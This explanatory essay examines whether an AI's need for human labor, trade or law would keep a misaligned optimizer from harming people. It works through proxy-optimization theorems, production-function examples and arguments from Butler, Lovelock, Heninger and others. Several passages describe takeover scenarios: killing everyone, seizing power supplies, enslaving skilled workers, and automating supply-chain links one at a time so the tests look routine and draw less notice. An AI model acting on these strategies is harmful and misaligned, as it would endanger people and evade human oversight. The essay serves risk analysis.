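# When harming people would hurt an AI's own goals: complementary inputs as a protection, and how substitutes end it

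## The basic model: when cutting an omitted attribute lowers the optimizer's own score

An optimizer is any system that chooses actions to maximize a given objective. A chess program is one, and economists often treat a profit-maximizing firm as another. AI safety researchers worry about powerful optimizers partly because nobody knows how to write down everything people care about. The goal an optimizer receives, its proxy objective, covers only some of what people care about. An omitted attribute is something people care about that the proxy objective does not mention and no rule protects, such as the fish in a river beside a factory whose manager has been told only to raise output. Researchers usually expect a strong optimizer to sacrifice omitted attributes, because the resources that sustain them could serve the objective instead.

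The exception is when the omitted attribute is an input that the optimizer needs. The same manager loses output when workers are too ill to come in, even without caring about their health. Economists call inputs complements when more of one makes the other more productive, and substitutes when one can replace the other in producing the same result. If people are complements to an AI system's machines, wiping people out would lower the system's score, so the system would have a reason to keep at least some of them alive and working even if its objective didn't include them.

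People disagree about how reassuring this is. Some expect AI to depend on human labor and human-run infrastructure for a long time, or expect trade, law and goodwill to restrain it. Others reply that AI systems will find substitutes for people, or that an optimizer can need people and still treat them badly. The disagreement rests on a little economics, which is easiest to follow in a model that leaves out the exception.

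### The exchange argument

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the state of the world by L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. Human utility U strictly increases in every attribute. A robot, their word for any AI agent, gets a proxy utility function that covers only J < L of the attributes and strictly increases in each one it covers. The model represents finite resources with a constraint function C, and a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. They assume that C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so raising any attribute brings the world closer to its limits and lowering one leaves room to spare. Each attribute i also has a lower bound b_i.

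Their Theorem 1 concerns where optimization ends up. If the robot settles on some final state, every omitted attribute in that state is at its lower bound. The proof works by an exchange:

1. Suppose the robot has settled on a state in which some omitted attribute i is still above b_i. Cut it by a small amount ε. The proxy does not depend on i, so the robot's score stays the same.
2. Because C strictly increases in i, the cut leaves slack in the resource constraint.
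3. Spend the slack on a listed attribute j, raising it by some small δ. The continuity of C guarantees that a small enough δ will fit.
4. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score, so the robot had not finished after all.

The size of the gain plays no part in this. An example from Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, makes that vivid. People in it care about happiness x and beauty y, true utility is x + y, and a state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 with neither attribute below zero. The best feasible state has both at about 3.32. An optimizer whose proxy is x alone ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. If the world started at 3 and 3, true utility has dropped from 6 to 4.25. The last whole unit of beauty, from 1 down to 0, bought less than 0.08 of happiness, and the optimizer made the trade anyway. (The theorem covers only the end state. As Neth points out, nothing follows about how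 quickly the optimizer gets there unless one assumes more about its path.)

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies the result to a model of economic growth. Consumption has two components, C₁ and C₂, where C₂ stands for something like fresh water, oxygen or a survivable air temperature. The AI maximizes utility from C₁ only. Capital grows by the output left after C₁, C₂ and depreciation, so each unit of C₂ is a unit the AI could have consumed as C₁ or invested. The AI therefore sets C₂ to its minimum, typically zero, and people die. But the model includes only the output that C₂ uses up, and leaves out the output added by workers whom fresh water keeps alive.

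### Where the exchange fails

The exchange depends on step 2, which assumes that a cut frees resources. Complementarity, where the omitted attribute is also an input to producing the listed one, breaks that assumption over part of the range. Cutting the omitted attribute saves the resources it was using but makes the listed attribute harder to produce. While the input is plentiful, the saving is larger and the exchange works as in the proof. Once the input is scarce, the lost productivity outweighs the saving, and a further cut lowers the optimizer's score. An optimizer that foresees this, or tries it and notices, stops there. That level is the floor, the lowest level of an omitted attribute that the optimizer maintains for its own purposes.

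Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's illustration, apparently by accident, gives the optimizer no reason to push omitted attributes below zero. In it, the designer of a content recommender cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement. In their simulation, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The proxy's optimum puts revenue and engagement at about 7.07 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1, whereas an even split of 5 each would give 20. But because a square grows in both directions from zero, pushing diversity below zero would use up resources rather than free them. C is therefore not increasing in that region, and the system would stop at zero even if the lower bound were minus a million. The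 formula was chosen for convenience and isn't evidence about real recommender systems, but it shows how much depends on the assumption that C is increasing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that reaching the lower bounds need not be a disaster, since the result depends on how low the bounds are. Their Theorem 2 makes this precise. Suppose that, for every level of human utility u, the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and are worth at least u to people is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u. Then for any u, however low, any incomplete proxy and any omitted attribute i, there is a threshold B such that, if b_i is below B, optimization eventually brings human utility down to u or less. The compactness condition is also necessary, so without it disaster is no longer guaranteed.

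The proof reuses the exchange. It starts from the state with the highest proxy score among all states worth at least u. Lowering attribute i a little and raising a listed attribute gives a proxy score higher than that of any state worth at least u. An optimizer that maximizes its proxy therefore ends up in a state worth less than u. The exchange is possible only if attribute i can still fall, so its lower bound has to be low enough.

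Neth challenges this condition. If the happiness-and-beauty example starts at 2 and 2 instead of 3 and 3, true utility rises from 4 to about 4.25. People end up slightly better off even though all the beauty is gone, but only because beauty could not fall below zero. Theorem 2 is thus too weak to establish harm in an actual case, because it doesn't specify where the bounds lie. Neth also finds it too strong, because compactness excludes every utility function that has a worst possible value, and proxies can plainly fail for those too. Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Where that holds, fully optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

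An input the optimizer needs seems to act like a raised lower bound, though this is an inference that neither paper proves. Suppose the optimizer stops cutting an attribute at 20 because cutting further would lower its own score. The final state is the same as if the attribute's lower bound had been 20 from the start. Whether the disaster in Theorem 2 occurs then depends on how bad 20 is, and the test in Actual Balance becomes whether life with the attribute at 20 is worse than life now.

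Unlike b_i, which is fixed in the model and which the robot cannot change, a floor is a by-product of how the optimizer currently produces what its objective counts, so it moves when technology or prices change. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) treats relations between people and AI systems as a bargaining problem and describes the limiting case, in which the value of human cooperation goes to zero as the AI's dependence on humans ends, even if several AIs compete for human partners.

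### Fixed proportions with a budget of 100

Calculating how high the floor is requires a production function, a formula that gives output for each combination of inputs. The simplest one with complements is Leontief production, named after the economist Wassily Leontief, in which inputs combine in fixed proportions and the scarcest one determines the output. Trucks and drivers come close to this, because a second driver adds no deliveries if there is only one truck.

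Suppose an optimizer has a budget of 100 to split between machines, k, and human upkeep, h, such as food, housing and medicine. Each costs 1 per unit. The objective counts only output, so upkeep is the omitted attribute. Output is min(k, h/0.25), so every machine needs a quarter of a unit of upkeep.

The optimizer starts with an even split, k = 50 and h = 50. Output is 50, because there are only 50 machines, though there is enough upkeep for 200. Each unit of money the optimizer moves from upkeep to machines adds one unit of output, until k = 80 and h = 20, where output is 80. Moving one more unit would give it 81 machines but only enough upkeep for 76. Output would fall by 4, to 76, so the optimizer stops at k = 80 and h = 20.

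By the time it stops, the optimizer has cut upkeep by 60 percent, from 50 to 20, and raised its own score by 60 percent. People who cite complementarity as a protection tend to be thinking of the point where the cutting stops, but the exchange argument correctly describes all the cuts up to that point.

The same example violates Theorem 1's assumption that C rises with h. A pair (y, h), where y is output, is feasible if there is enough money, y + h ≤ 100, and enough upkeep, y ≤ 4h. So C(y, h) is the larger of y + h − 100 and y − 4h. The money term rises with h, but the upkeep term falls. An optimizer that maximizes output reaches the money limit when h is above 20 and the upkeep limit when h is below 20. Below 20, cutting h therefore tightens the constraint.

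If the upkeep requirement falls from 0.25 to 0.01 units per machine, the optimizer buys about 99 machines and keeps about 1 unit of upkeep, so the floor drops from 20 to about 1. The inputs are still perfect complements. Output without any upkeep would still be zero, and no number of extra machines would make up for the missing unit. In general, with a requirement of a units per machine, the floor is 100a/(1 + a). Something like this happens when better tools let one technician look after a hundred machines instead of four. The machines still can't run without technicians, but they need far fewer of them.

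Naming people in the objective does not always protect them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the attribute model to proxies that list every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. When the feasible set is bounded, some proxy of this kind is sure to reduce human value to η or lower in the limit of strong optimization if and only if some point on the frontier is worth η or less to people. In the paper's example, a restaurant agent's objective includes both meals served and customer satisfaction, but the agent still gives up satisfaction completely because the frontier includes states with no satisfaction and the objective weights meals a little too heavily. The paper proves that such proxies exist but does not establish how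 likely training is to produce one.

Their result depends on the shape of the feasible region, which complementarity changes. In the budget example, states with h below 20 are not on the frontier, since moving to h = 20 and y = 80 gives more of both output and upkeep. Any optimizer whose proxy rises in both attributes therefore ends at h = 20 or above, however small the weight on upkeep. Without the dependence, the frontier extends down to h = 0. In this example, a small weight on people therefore gives the same guarantee as a productive need for them, and only a larger weight gives more.

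### Letting the inputs substitute

Fixed proportions are an extreme case, since most pairs of inputs can replace each other to some degree. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. John Hicks and Joan Robinson introduced it independently in 1932 and 1933, according to the HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*. Bergstrom (2015), in *Lecture Notes on Elasticity of Substitution*, defines it through a firm that minimizes its costs. When the relative price of two inputs changes, the firm changes the ratio in which it uses them, and σ is the percentage change in the input ratio divided by the percentage change in the price ratio, ignoring the sign. At σ = 0 the firm keeps the same ratio whatever the prices, and as σ goes to infinity, even the slightest price difference makes it switch entirely to one input.

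A CES production function (for constant elasticity of substitution) is a standard formula in which σ is the same everywhere and can take any value one likes. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow explored the family in a 1961 paper. With two inputs and equal weights it reads

output = (½k^ρ + ½h^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

The Minneapolis Fed's *The CES Production Functions* describes the two ends of the range. At ρ = 1, the formula is a weighted sum and the inputs are perfect substitutes. As ρ goes to minus infinity, it becomes the minimum of the two inputs, which is Leontief production again. Between these ends, at σ = 1, the inputs multiply, which is the Cobb–Douglas case.

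Suppose the optimizer has this technology and the same budget of 100. From Bergstrom's equations, the cheapest ratio of upkeep to machines with equal weights is h/k = p^(−σ), where p is the cost of upkeep relative to machines. If machines cost 1 and upkeep costs p, the optimizer buys h = 100/(p + p^σ) of upkeep. When both cost 1, it buys 50 whatever σ is, so an observer who saw only those prices could not tell complements from substitutes.

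When the cost of upkeep rises from 1 to 4, the optimizer reduces h from 50 to about 16.7 at σ = 0.5, to 5 at σ = 2, and to about 0.0001, effectively zero, at σ = 10. The table also includes σ = 0 and σ = 1, and a variant in which upkeep stays at 1 and machines become cheaper instead.

| σ | Upkeep kept: upkeep costs 4, machines cost 1 | Upkeep kept: upkeep costs 1, machines cost 0.25 | Output with no upkeep and 100 machines |
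|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 66.7 | 0 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 46.3 |

Even with perfect complements, the optimizer cuts upkeep by more than half when it becomes four times as expensive, because a fixed budget buys less of everything. The variant with cheap machines is probably closer to what people expect of AI. In that variant, the optimizer keeps more upkeep than the original 50 when σ is below 1, because it can afford many more machines and the machines need people. When σ is above 1, it keeps less. The relative price is the same in both columns, so knowing that machines have become cheap relative to people is not enough to tell which way the floor moves. That also depends on σ and on whether the budget buys more than before.

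The formula has two limitations. First, in a CES function with σ between 1 and infinity, the first small amount of a missing input is extremely productive, so the optimizer always keeps some of it. But the algebra only guarantees a positive amount, which could be 0.0001 units of food and housing, too little to keep anyone alive. Second, σ describes how inputs trade off within one technology. A replacement technology that does an input's job in a different way, at some cost per unit, can remove the floor on that input even where σ was zero.

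### Essential, kept, and enough

Discussions of whether AI will "need" people tend to run three claims together, and the examples pull them apart.

An input is essential if output is zero without it, regardless of the other inputs. In the CES family, every input is essential when σ is 1 or less. When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, and Bergstrom's notes define the mean as zero if any input is zero. At σ = 1 the inputs multiply, so a single zero also makes output zero. Calling people essential therefore describes only what happens at h = 0, a point that an optimizer with any use for output will avoid. At a requirement of 0.01 per machine, people are essential, but the optimizer still cuts upkeep from 50 to 1.

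An optimizer may keep some of an input even when the input isn't essential. At σ = 2, with upkeep costing 4 a unit, the optimizer could drop upkeep and still produce 25, but it keeps 5 units because they raise output to about 31. So evidence that AI could run without people doesn't establish that it would get rid of them. An AI system may also be paying for human work that it could do without.

The production function contains no information about whether the optimizer maintains enough upkeep for the people concerned. Suppose one unit of upkeep supports one person in decent health, and 50 people live on the original 50 units. At the floor of 20, either 20 of them live as before and 30 get nothing, or all 50 try to live on two-fifths of what they had. The formula includes only total h, so the optimizer picks whichever it finds more productive. If the job requires particular skills, it will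 presumably favor people who have them. The optimizer keeps those 20 units only because they lead to output, which gives it no reason to provide for childhood, old age, or an afternoon off that does not make anyone work better.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyze a deliberate safeguard, a robot that must hold every omitted attribute at its starting value. They prove that for such a robot, a gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in true utility. In the budget example, that rule would have left upkeep at 50. They concede that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Complementarity is attractive because nobody has to do this. The optimizer works out the floor for itself, but it sets the floor where its own output peaks. A sound argument that AI cannot do without, say, the technicians who run chip factories would be a reason to expect a floor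 under those technicians, but extending the floor to anyone else would take a further argument.

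## The case that AI will need human labor and infrastructure

People who expect AI to need humans usually think a particular input will be essential, such as labor to build and repair machines, electricity, computer chips, or a planet cool enough to operate on. These inputs differ in who or what supplies them and in how long AI would need them. Most proponents expect the need to end at some point, although the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks people and robots will stay complements.

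### Machines that cannot reproduce

The argument is older than computers. In June 1863 the future novelist Samuel Butler wrote a letter to *The Press*, a New Zealand newspaper, under the name Cellarius. *Darwin Among the Machines* applied the theory of evolution to machinery. Butler thought that people were creating their own successors, and that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

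Butler expected the machines to be kind masters. He wrote that people on the whole treat their livestock kindly, and that the machines would depend on people as people depend on animals. They would need humans to build new machines, fuel and repair them, and break up worn-out ones for parts. If Britain lost all its animals and all its foreign trade at once, he argued, a fearful number of people would die, and machines would be "as badly off or even worse" if mankind disappeared.

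Butler thought the machines would depend on people only "until the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed", meaning until machines can build machines without help. He wavers over whether that will happen. He writes that this job "will remain always in our hands", but a few lines later he grants that the machines may acquire the ability, "inasmuch as man's interest lies in that direction", and jokes that nothing would please people more than a fertile union between two steam engines. People would find self-reproducing machines so useful that they would work to create them, and the machines would then no longer need them. Machines already helped to make machines in 1863, though Butler considered the prospect of their reproducing without help very remote.

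None of this reassures him. He ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, and says that if people can no longer destroy them, they are already enslaved.

### A planet cool enough for machines

The scientist James Lovelock proposed an input that machines might need even after they could reproduce. He is best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings form a self-regulating system that keeps Earth habitable. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicts that today's AI systems will give rise to "cyborgs", his word for electronic beings that design and build themselves. Because they build themselves, Lovelock's scenario already meets Butler's condition.

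The cyborgs would still need somewhere to live, and the Sun is slowly getting hotter. It gives off about 20 percent more heat than it did 3.5 billion years ago, according to *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock’s latest book Novacene*, an Earth Day summary of the book. Plants on land and in the ocean offset this by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Lovelock thinks that if Earth's temperature reached 47°C, the heating would soon become irreversible, and that the tipping point may be lower. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract adapted from the book, he writes that "Gaia will keep the peace", because the cyborgs would, for their own sake, join people in keeping the planet cool.

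This argument works only if electronic life could not operate on a much hotter Earth. Even then, it is unclear why the protection would cover people. Lovelock writes that the cyborgs will need "us and the whole organic world", but in his account vegetation removes the carbon dioxide. An AI that kept the forests and the plankton but got rid of the people would, by this mechanism, still have a cool planet. People might be worth keeping if they helped manage the climate, but then the argument depends on human labor again, and the cyborgs are supposed to be thousands and later millions of times more intelligent than their helpers.

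Lovelock claims only that the cyborgs will need organic life "initially at least", and he mentions two ways the need could end. They might leave Earth, or they might replace plants with electronic light collectors, which would reduce the oxygen in the air. The planet might then still regulate itself, but no longer in a way that suits life like ours. He hopes for a "peaceful retirement" for humans during the first stage of the transition.

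### Electricity, chips and the people who make them

The most concrete version of the argument is about the equipment that AI runs on now. Jeffrey Heninger, in an essay for AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop, responds to a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. In it, a powerful AI kills everyone on Earth in the same second, without warning. Heninger points out that making the other side lose is not enough to win, because both sides can lose. His argument goes roughly as follows:

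1. AI systems run on electricity from a grid whose power plants people operate. Countless parts in it can break, and people are essential to making many of the replacements.
2. GPUs, the processors that most advanced AI runs on, last about five to seven years.
3. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Each step has only a few key players, and the steps take place in different parts of the world.
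4. Much of the know-how is tacit. Engineers carry it in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship and experience, and other organizations have found it difficult to copy.
5. An AI that killed these people would therefore destroy the system that keeps it running, so killing everyone would be a form of suicide.

Data centers depend on people who run the grid, make the chips and do other jobs. Their labor and knowledge remain essential inputs for the AI until it can do all of those jobs itself and, on Heninger's account, has good evidence that it can.

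*The AI apocalypse myth*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes AI and humans as symbiotic and calls exterminating humans "mass suicide" for AIs. It adds that an AI that attempted this would have to fight both humanity and most other AIs, which would prefer to go on existing. As one commenter replies, the other AIs would lose this reason to intervene if they all concluded that they could survive without people.

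The essay also treats the dependence as one-sided, since people can live without AI but AI can't live without people. But *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that performs at or above human level across a wide variety of tasks), notes that people could become dependent on AI if it did most of the work in society. Both sides would then lose if they separated, and whichever could sooner rebuild what it had lost would have the advantage.

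### Testing the replacements

Heninger accepts that an AI much more capable than people might be able to work out how to run a chip factory on its own, but he thinks it would have to test its abilities before relying on them. Otherwise, its whole future would depend on skills it had never used. Better robots would reduce this risk but not remove it, just as most people have the hands a craft requires and still find it hard to learn.

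Heninger argues that if an AI ran all the tests before attacking, people would have a much better chance of noticing. It may be very hard to tell whether a superintelligent AI is lying about its goals, but it is much easier to tell whether it is manufacturing semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid. People might even ask an AI to show that it can recreate itself, for instance by designing von Neumann probes (self-replicating spacecraft), but Heninger thinks that request would be obviously dangerous.

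This is the most useful part of his argument, because it turns a fact about supply chains into something people could watch for. But watching helps only if people object to what they see. A company that asked its AI to take over maintenance at a power plant would be pleased if the test succeeded. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that there is a strong economic incentive to replace workers with AI whenever doing so is affordable, which is also Butler's point about "man's interest". A commenter on *The AI apocalypse myth* gives the example of Uber, which tried to develop driverless cars even though it needed human drivers to make money. The drivers kept working for Uber while it did this.

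The warning would be clearest if an AI tried to run the whole supply chain, from mines to data centers, without any people. It would be much less clear if different companies automated one link at a time for ordinary commercial reasons, because each test would look like a product launch and the AI would not have to hide anything. The AI might still lack evidence that the links worked together without people to fix problems between them, and testing that would be harder to pass off as routine.

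An AI could also try to enslave or perfectly persuade the people with the relevant skills until it had learned to replace them. Heninger thinks this is possible but significantly harder than persuading a small group of the AI's choosing, because it would have to control everyone whose work is essential, and those people live all over the world. In his argument, the scattered supply chain therefore makes skilled people harder to control as well as making their know-how harder to copy.

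Heninger last considers the objection that an AI may not care whether it survives. He replies that Yudkowsky's scenario already assumes an AI with long-term goals, and such an AI has to survive to keep pursuing them. An AI without long-term goals would have less reason to spare people, but also less reason to seize resources and kill people in the first place. He concedes that this does not rule out murder-suicide, which humans sometimes commit. In the basic model's terms, the floor protects people only from an optimizer that counts the output it would lose later.

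A commenter on the essay agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days after it began to carry out its plans, and thought the interesting question was how many. The commenter found Heninger unhelpful on that question, writing that he had not tried to think like an AI that wanted to solve these problems and so had overstated several of them by missing "obvious partial mitigations".

The comment doesn't list the mitigations, but some are easy to think of. Existing chips would keep working for a while after the factories closed. If each lasts six years and a data center's chips are spread evenly in age, half of them will still be working three years after the last delivery. An AI that had solved the electricity problem could also run on fewer chips, or stockpile spares in advance, and use the time to learn how to make more. It would still need a chip industry eventually, but before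 acting it would only have to replace enough of the supply chain to last until it could replace the rest. Electricity is probably the stricter limit, because a data center can run for years without new chips but stops when it loses power.

The argument is also narrower than the word "suicide" suggests. Another commenter on *The AI apocalypse myth* called it a valid argument against complete or almost complete extinction in the short to medium term, which seems about right. An AI could kill most people without committing suicide if it kept the engineers and whoever grew their food. *The AI apocalypse myth* itself expects AIs to eventually stop needing humans, "just like when a child becomes independent of its parents". It expects this to take a long time, because physical machinery changes more slowly than software, and after that it relies on AIs being compassionate.

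### Wolves, bees and caretakers

Another version of the argument comes from biology, where one species sometimes spares another that it could easily harm. Geladas, a kind of monkey, let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, which would be easy prey. The leading explanation is that the wolves protect the geladas from other predators and the geladas help the wolves find rodents, so both do better if the wolves leave the young alone. Biologists call this mutualism, and it doesn't require the two sides to be equally strong. People could wipe out bees with enough effort, but because bees pollinate crops, people have a selfish reason to keep them alive, even if they haven't always acted on it.

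AI may have reason to keep people even if its goals conflict with theirs, if it depends on them as people depend on bees. One suggestion is that it would need their senses and hands. An AI that wanted to collect a rare orchid could build many robots, hire people for the whole job, or do the searching itself and leave the picking to people. It might also want people to train its robots or teach it about emotion and art. Even an AI with no present use for people might keep some in case they became useful later.

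These inputs and their time limit are vaguer than Heninger's. The AI would need human senses and hands for as long as employing people cost less than building a substitute. Training robots is an odd example, because the better people do it, the sooner the job disappears. The AI could keep people in reserve for much longer, but the reserve could be very small.

Proponents of the mutualism argument accept that an AI might in some sense farm people, but they do not think this would be a catastrophe. Domestic Bengal cats no longer have to spend energy looking for food, and proponents think people might likewise flourish more in an AI's care than on their own. Butler made a similar point in 1863, when he wrote that man would "probably be better off in his state of domestication". AI could therefore need people even in a world that many of them would hate to live in, as some proponents openly say.

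They also argue that greater capability would not by itself make AI more dangerous, because it would make it easier to cooperate with people or avoid them as well as to kill them. But greater capability would also make it easier to do without people, which this argument leaves out. Bees are protected in this argument because nobody can easily replace them as pollinators. An AI much better than people at engineering could presumably replace most things more easily than people can.

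Humans may be hardest to replace as a backup that keeps working when the machines fail. *Living with AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical AI that keeps humans as caretakers because they can improvise in an emergency that its own systems were not built to handle. The AI would need them until it had an artificial backup that it trusted as much. Getting one could take longer than learning to make chips, because tests on known tasks give little evidence of how a system would handle unforeseen emergencies.

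A commenter on *Living with AGI* doubts that the AI would choose people as its caretakers. Sealed systems with a lot of redundancy might be more robust, and people could be a "strategic liability" because they and their societies are unpredictable. The commenter also sees a contradiction in the essay's scenario, in which the AI engineers its caretakers to be happy, because fully obedient and content people may lose the flexibility that made them worth keeping. If so, the AI would have to leave its caretakers some independence, which would be good for them but make them riskier to the AI.

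### Irreplaceable, or just useful

The orchid and chip examples could both be labeled "AI will need us", but they are different kinds of argument. In the chip example, the AI loses something it can't get any other way. The orchid example is an argument from gains from trade, since the AI loses a convenient supplier. Economists have long pointed out that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, so an AI might profit from dealing with people it didn't strictly need.

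Sotala and Yampolskiy explain that gains from trade may not protect people, because an AI might be willing and able to eliminate them and put a better trading partner in their place. Humans do something similar when they clear a forest to build homes. People's safety therefore depends partly on what else the AI could do with the resources they use.

Suppose people use resources worth 10 to an AI and do work worth 30 to it. Trading with them gains it 20. If machines made from the same resources would do work worth 50, replacing the people would gain it 40, before the switch itself is counted. Trade is still profitable, but it protects the people only if getting rid of them and building the machines would use up more than the extra 20.

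If human workers are irreplaceable, the machines worth 50 do not exist. If nothing else can do what chip engineers do, an AI that kills them loses everything that depends on new chips, and no amount of spending can make up for the loss. Heninger's argument is of this kind as long as his facts hold. Once replacements exist but are unproven, his testing reply becomes an argument about the risk of switching, since the AI would be staking its survival on them. That risk could be enormous, but it falls with every successful test, whereas if there were no replacement at all, the AI's confidence would make no difference.

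Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss gains from trade along with proposals to control AI by legal and economic means. Their survey has no separate heading for the claim that people are irreplaceable, but it does discuss dependence on human labor as a limit on speed. Intelligent machines could repeatedly design faster hardware and run on it, but only as quickly as any humans in the manufacturing process allowed. A rapid acceleration would therefore require automating a large part of hardware manufacturing. They add that this "may already be achieved by the time that AGI is developed", in which case chip engineers would no longer be essential when AGI arrived, and its need for them would not restrain it.

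## The case from trade, law and goodwill

An AI that could do every human job might still do better by dealing with people than by getting rid of them. If it turned on them, it would lose the gains from trade, it might weaken the laws that protect its own property, and people who had been cooperating would start to resist. On this view, people can be safe even if they are replaceable as workers, but only if the AI can't keep these benefits without them. Most of the objections are to that condition.

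### Trading with someone worse at everything

Suppose an AI has one rack of servers to run on. In a day it can produce either 100 designs or 10 repairs, while a person can produce either 1 design or 5 repairs. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 designs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only a fifth of a design. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in repairs because the person gives up less to make one.

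If the AI needs five repairs a day and does them itself, it spends half the day on them and makes 50 designs. If it gives the person 15 designs in exchange for the repairs, it can design all day and keep 85. The person gets 15 designs instead of the 1 they could have made alone. Any exchange rate between 0.2 and 10 designs per repair leaves both better off.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein apply this to AI. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It is better than people at maintaining servers, but it can't use the same computing to steer repair robots and search for primes. It may therefore hire people and pay them with something it can make easily, such as a vaccine formula. Becoming smarter would not end the arrangement, because the AI's computing would become more valuable too.

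Whether an AI would gain by hiring people depends largely on what it is short of. It can copy itself, so it is unlikely to be short of time, but it could be short of chips or energy. An AI short of chips could gain by hiring people, because they do not need AI chips to live. But people do need energy, and an AI short of energy would have no reason to give them any if it could do the same work with less than they use. In that case, Salib and Goldstein write, the AI would want to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They add that a very capable AI might solve its energy shortage, for instance with fusion, and then be short of chips instead.

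Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. Suppose better robots let the AI do 400 repairs a day. In the time one repair takes, it could now make a quarter of a design, so it will trade at most 1.25 designs for the person's five repairs. The person still has the comparative advantage in repairs, and both can still gain a little. But if the person needs to earn 2 designs a day to stay alive, this trade won't support them.

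### Taking instead of trading

The theorem takes the two parties and their property as given. It compares trading with not trading, and robbery isn't one of the options.

Suppose a person uses some land and electricity to produce goods worth 5 a day to an AI, which pays 3 for them. The AI could use the same land and electricity to produce goods worth 8 a day. It might offer to rent these resources for 4 a day, which the person should accept because they earn only 3 now, or it could take them without paying.

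| What the AI does | AI's gain per day | Person's income per day |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the goods | 2 | 3 |
| Rents the resources | 4 | 4 |
| Takes the resources | 8, before the cost of taking | 0 |

Trade is profitable in this example, but taking yields 4 a day more than the better of the two honest deals. If taking has a one-time cost of 4,000, including weapons, damage and the risk of losing, the extra gain covers that cost after 1,000 days. Salib and Goldstein concede that selling off resources protects people only until the resources have been sold. After that, human labor has to be worth something to the AI for people to stay protected.

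### Law among the machines

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that a shared legal system could protect people even when their labor is worth very little. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he asks which country you would choose if you had to leave your own. You would look for one where your skills were in demand, goods were cheap and you did not have to fear theft or violence. You would pay little attention to how its people answered a survey about their values. By the same test, Hanson argues, people should want capable, law-abiding robots, as long as the robots are not vastly more capable than people.

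Once robots are vastly more capable, the choice is more like picking a country to retire in. People would have few skills to offer and would live off what they own, so they would mostly need robots to respect property rights. Hanson expects people could have "a long and prosperous future" if robots keep the peace with them using the same law that robots use among themselves.

He says little about why the robots would go on including people in that law. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on LessWrong, offers a mechanism. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants, and everyone pays for the constant fighting. Law amounts to a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. Two things hold the group together, and neither depends on human feelings:

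1. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority without alerting people who would punish the plot. The more people they recruit, the likelier someone is to report them.
2. A successful robbery sets a precedent. Others will find it easier to organize the next one, and some of those who joined the first may be its victims.

The second reason, fear of setting a precedent, is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose ten equally powerful AIs each own 100, and all humans together own 10. If the AIs robbed the humans and split the proceeds equally, each would gain 1. An AI should leave the humans alone if the precedent would raise its chance of losing everything by more than about 1 percentage point. If the humans instead owned 900 and each AI owned 10, each AI would gain 90, and only a 90-point rise in that risk would deter it. The fear of precedent therefore protects people best when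 they have little worth taking. While they own most of the world, as they do now, they need other defenses, though they presumably have more of them.

Both reasons weaken if an obvious line separates those inside the law from those outside it. If every AI expects the robbery to stop at humans, robbing them hardly raises its own risk of being robbed. A clear line also makes a plot easier to join, because each AI can guess which side the others will take without asking. The LessWrong post therefore warns against giving humans and AIs separate laws, and suggests that people would be safer among a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures that blurred the line. It also concedes that law can't restrain an agent more powerful than everyone else combined.

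History suggests that people can draw such lines. European settlers in the Americas had courts and land titles for themselves, but often took land by conquest even though they were productive enough to buy much of it. The Portuguese Inquisition is a more mixed case. It seized all the assets of its victims, many of them merchants from families of Jewish origin, according to the historian Pieter Emmer, whom Salib and Goldstein quote. Foreign merchants could not recover loans from a debtor in prison, so they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchants. Robbing a minority hurt trade for others, as the argument predicts, but it went on anyway, probably because the Inquisition kept the assets while other people bore most of the losses.

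A commenter under Hanson's post objected that if engineers can build robots to value obeying the law, they could give them other values too. That objection would be good if respect for the law had to be built in, but the hope in the LessWrong post is that AIs would obey the law for selfish reasons, whatever values their engineers managed to instill. It is hard to tell from human societies how far selfishness is enough, because compassion also discourages people from robbing the weak. The post therefore looks at how societies treat criminals and hated minorities, whom many people wouldn't mind robbing. It offers a guess, not based on extensive research, that the law still protects these groups a good deal.

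### A game with and without contracts

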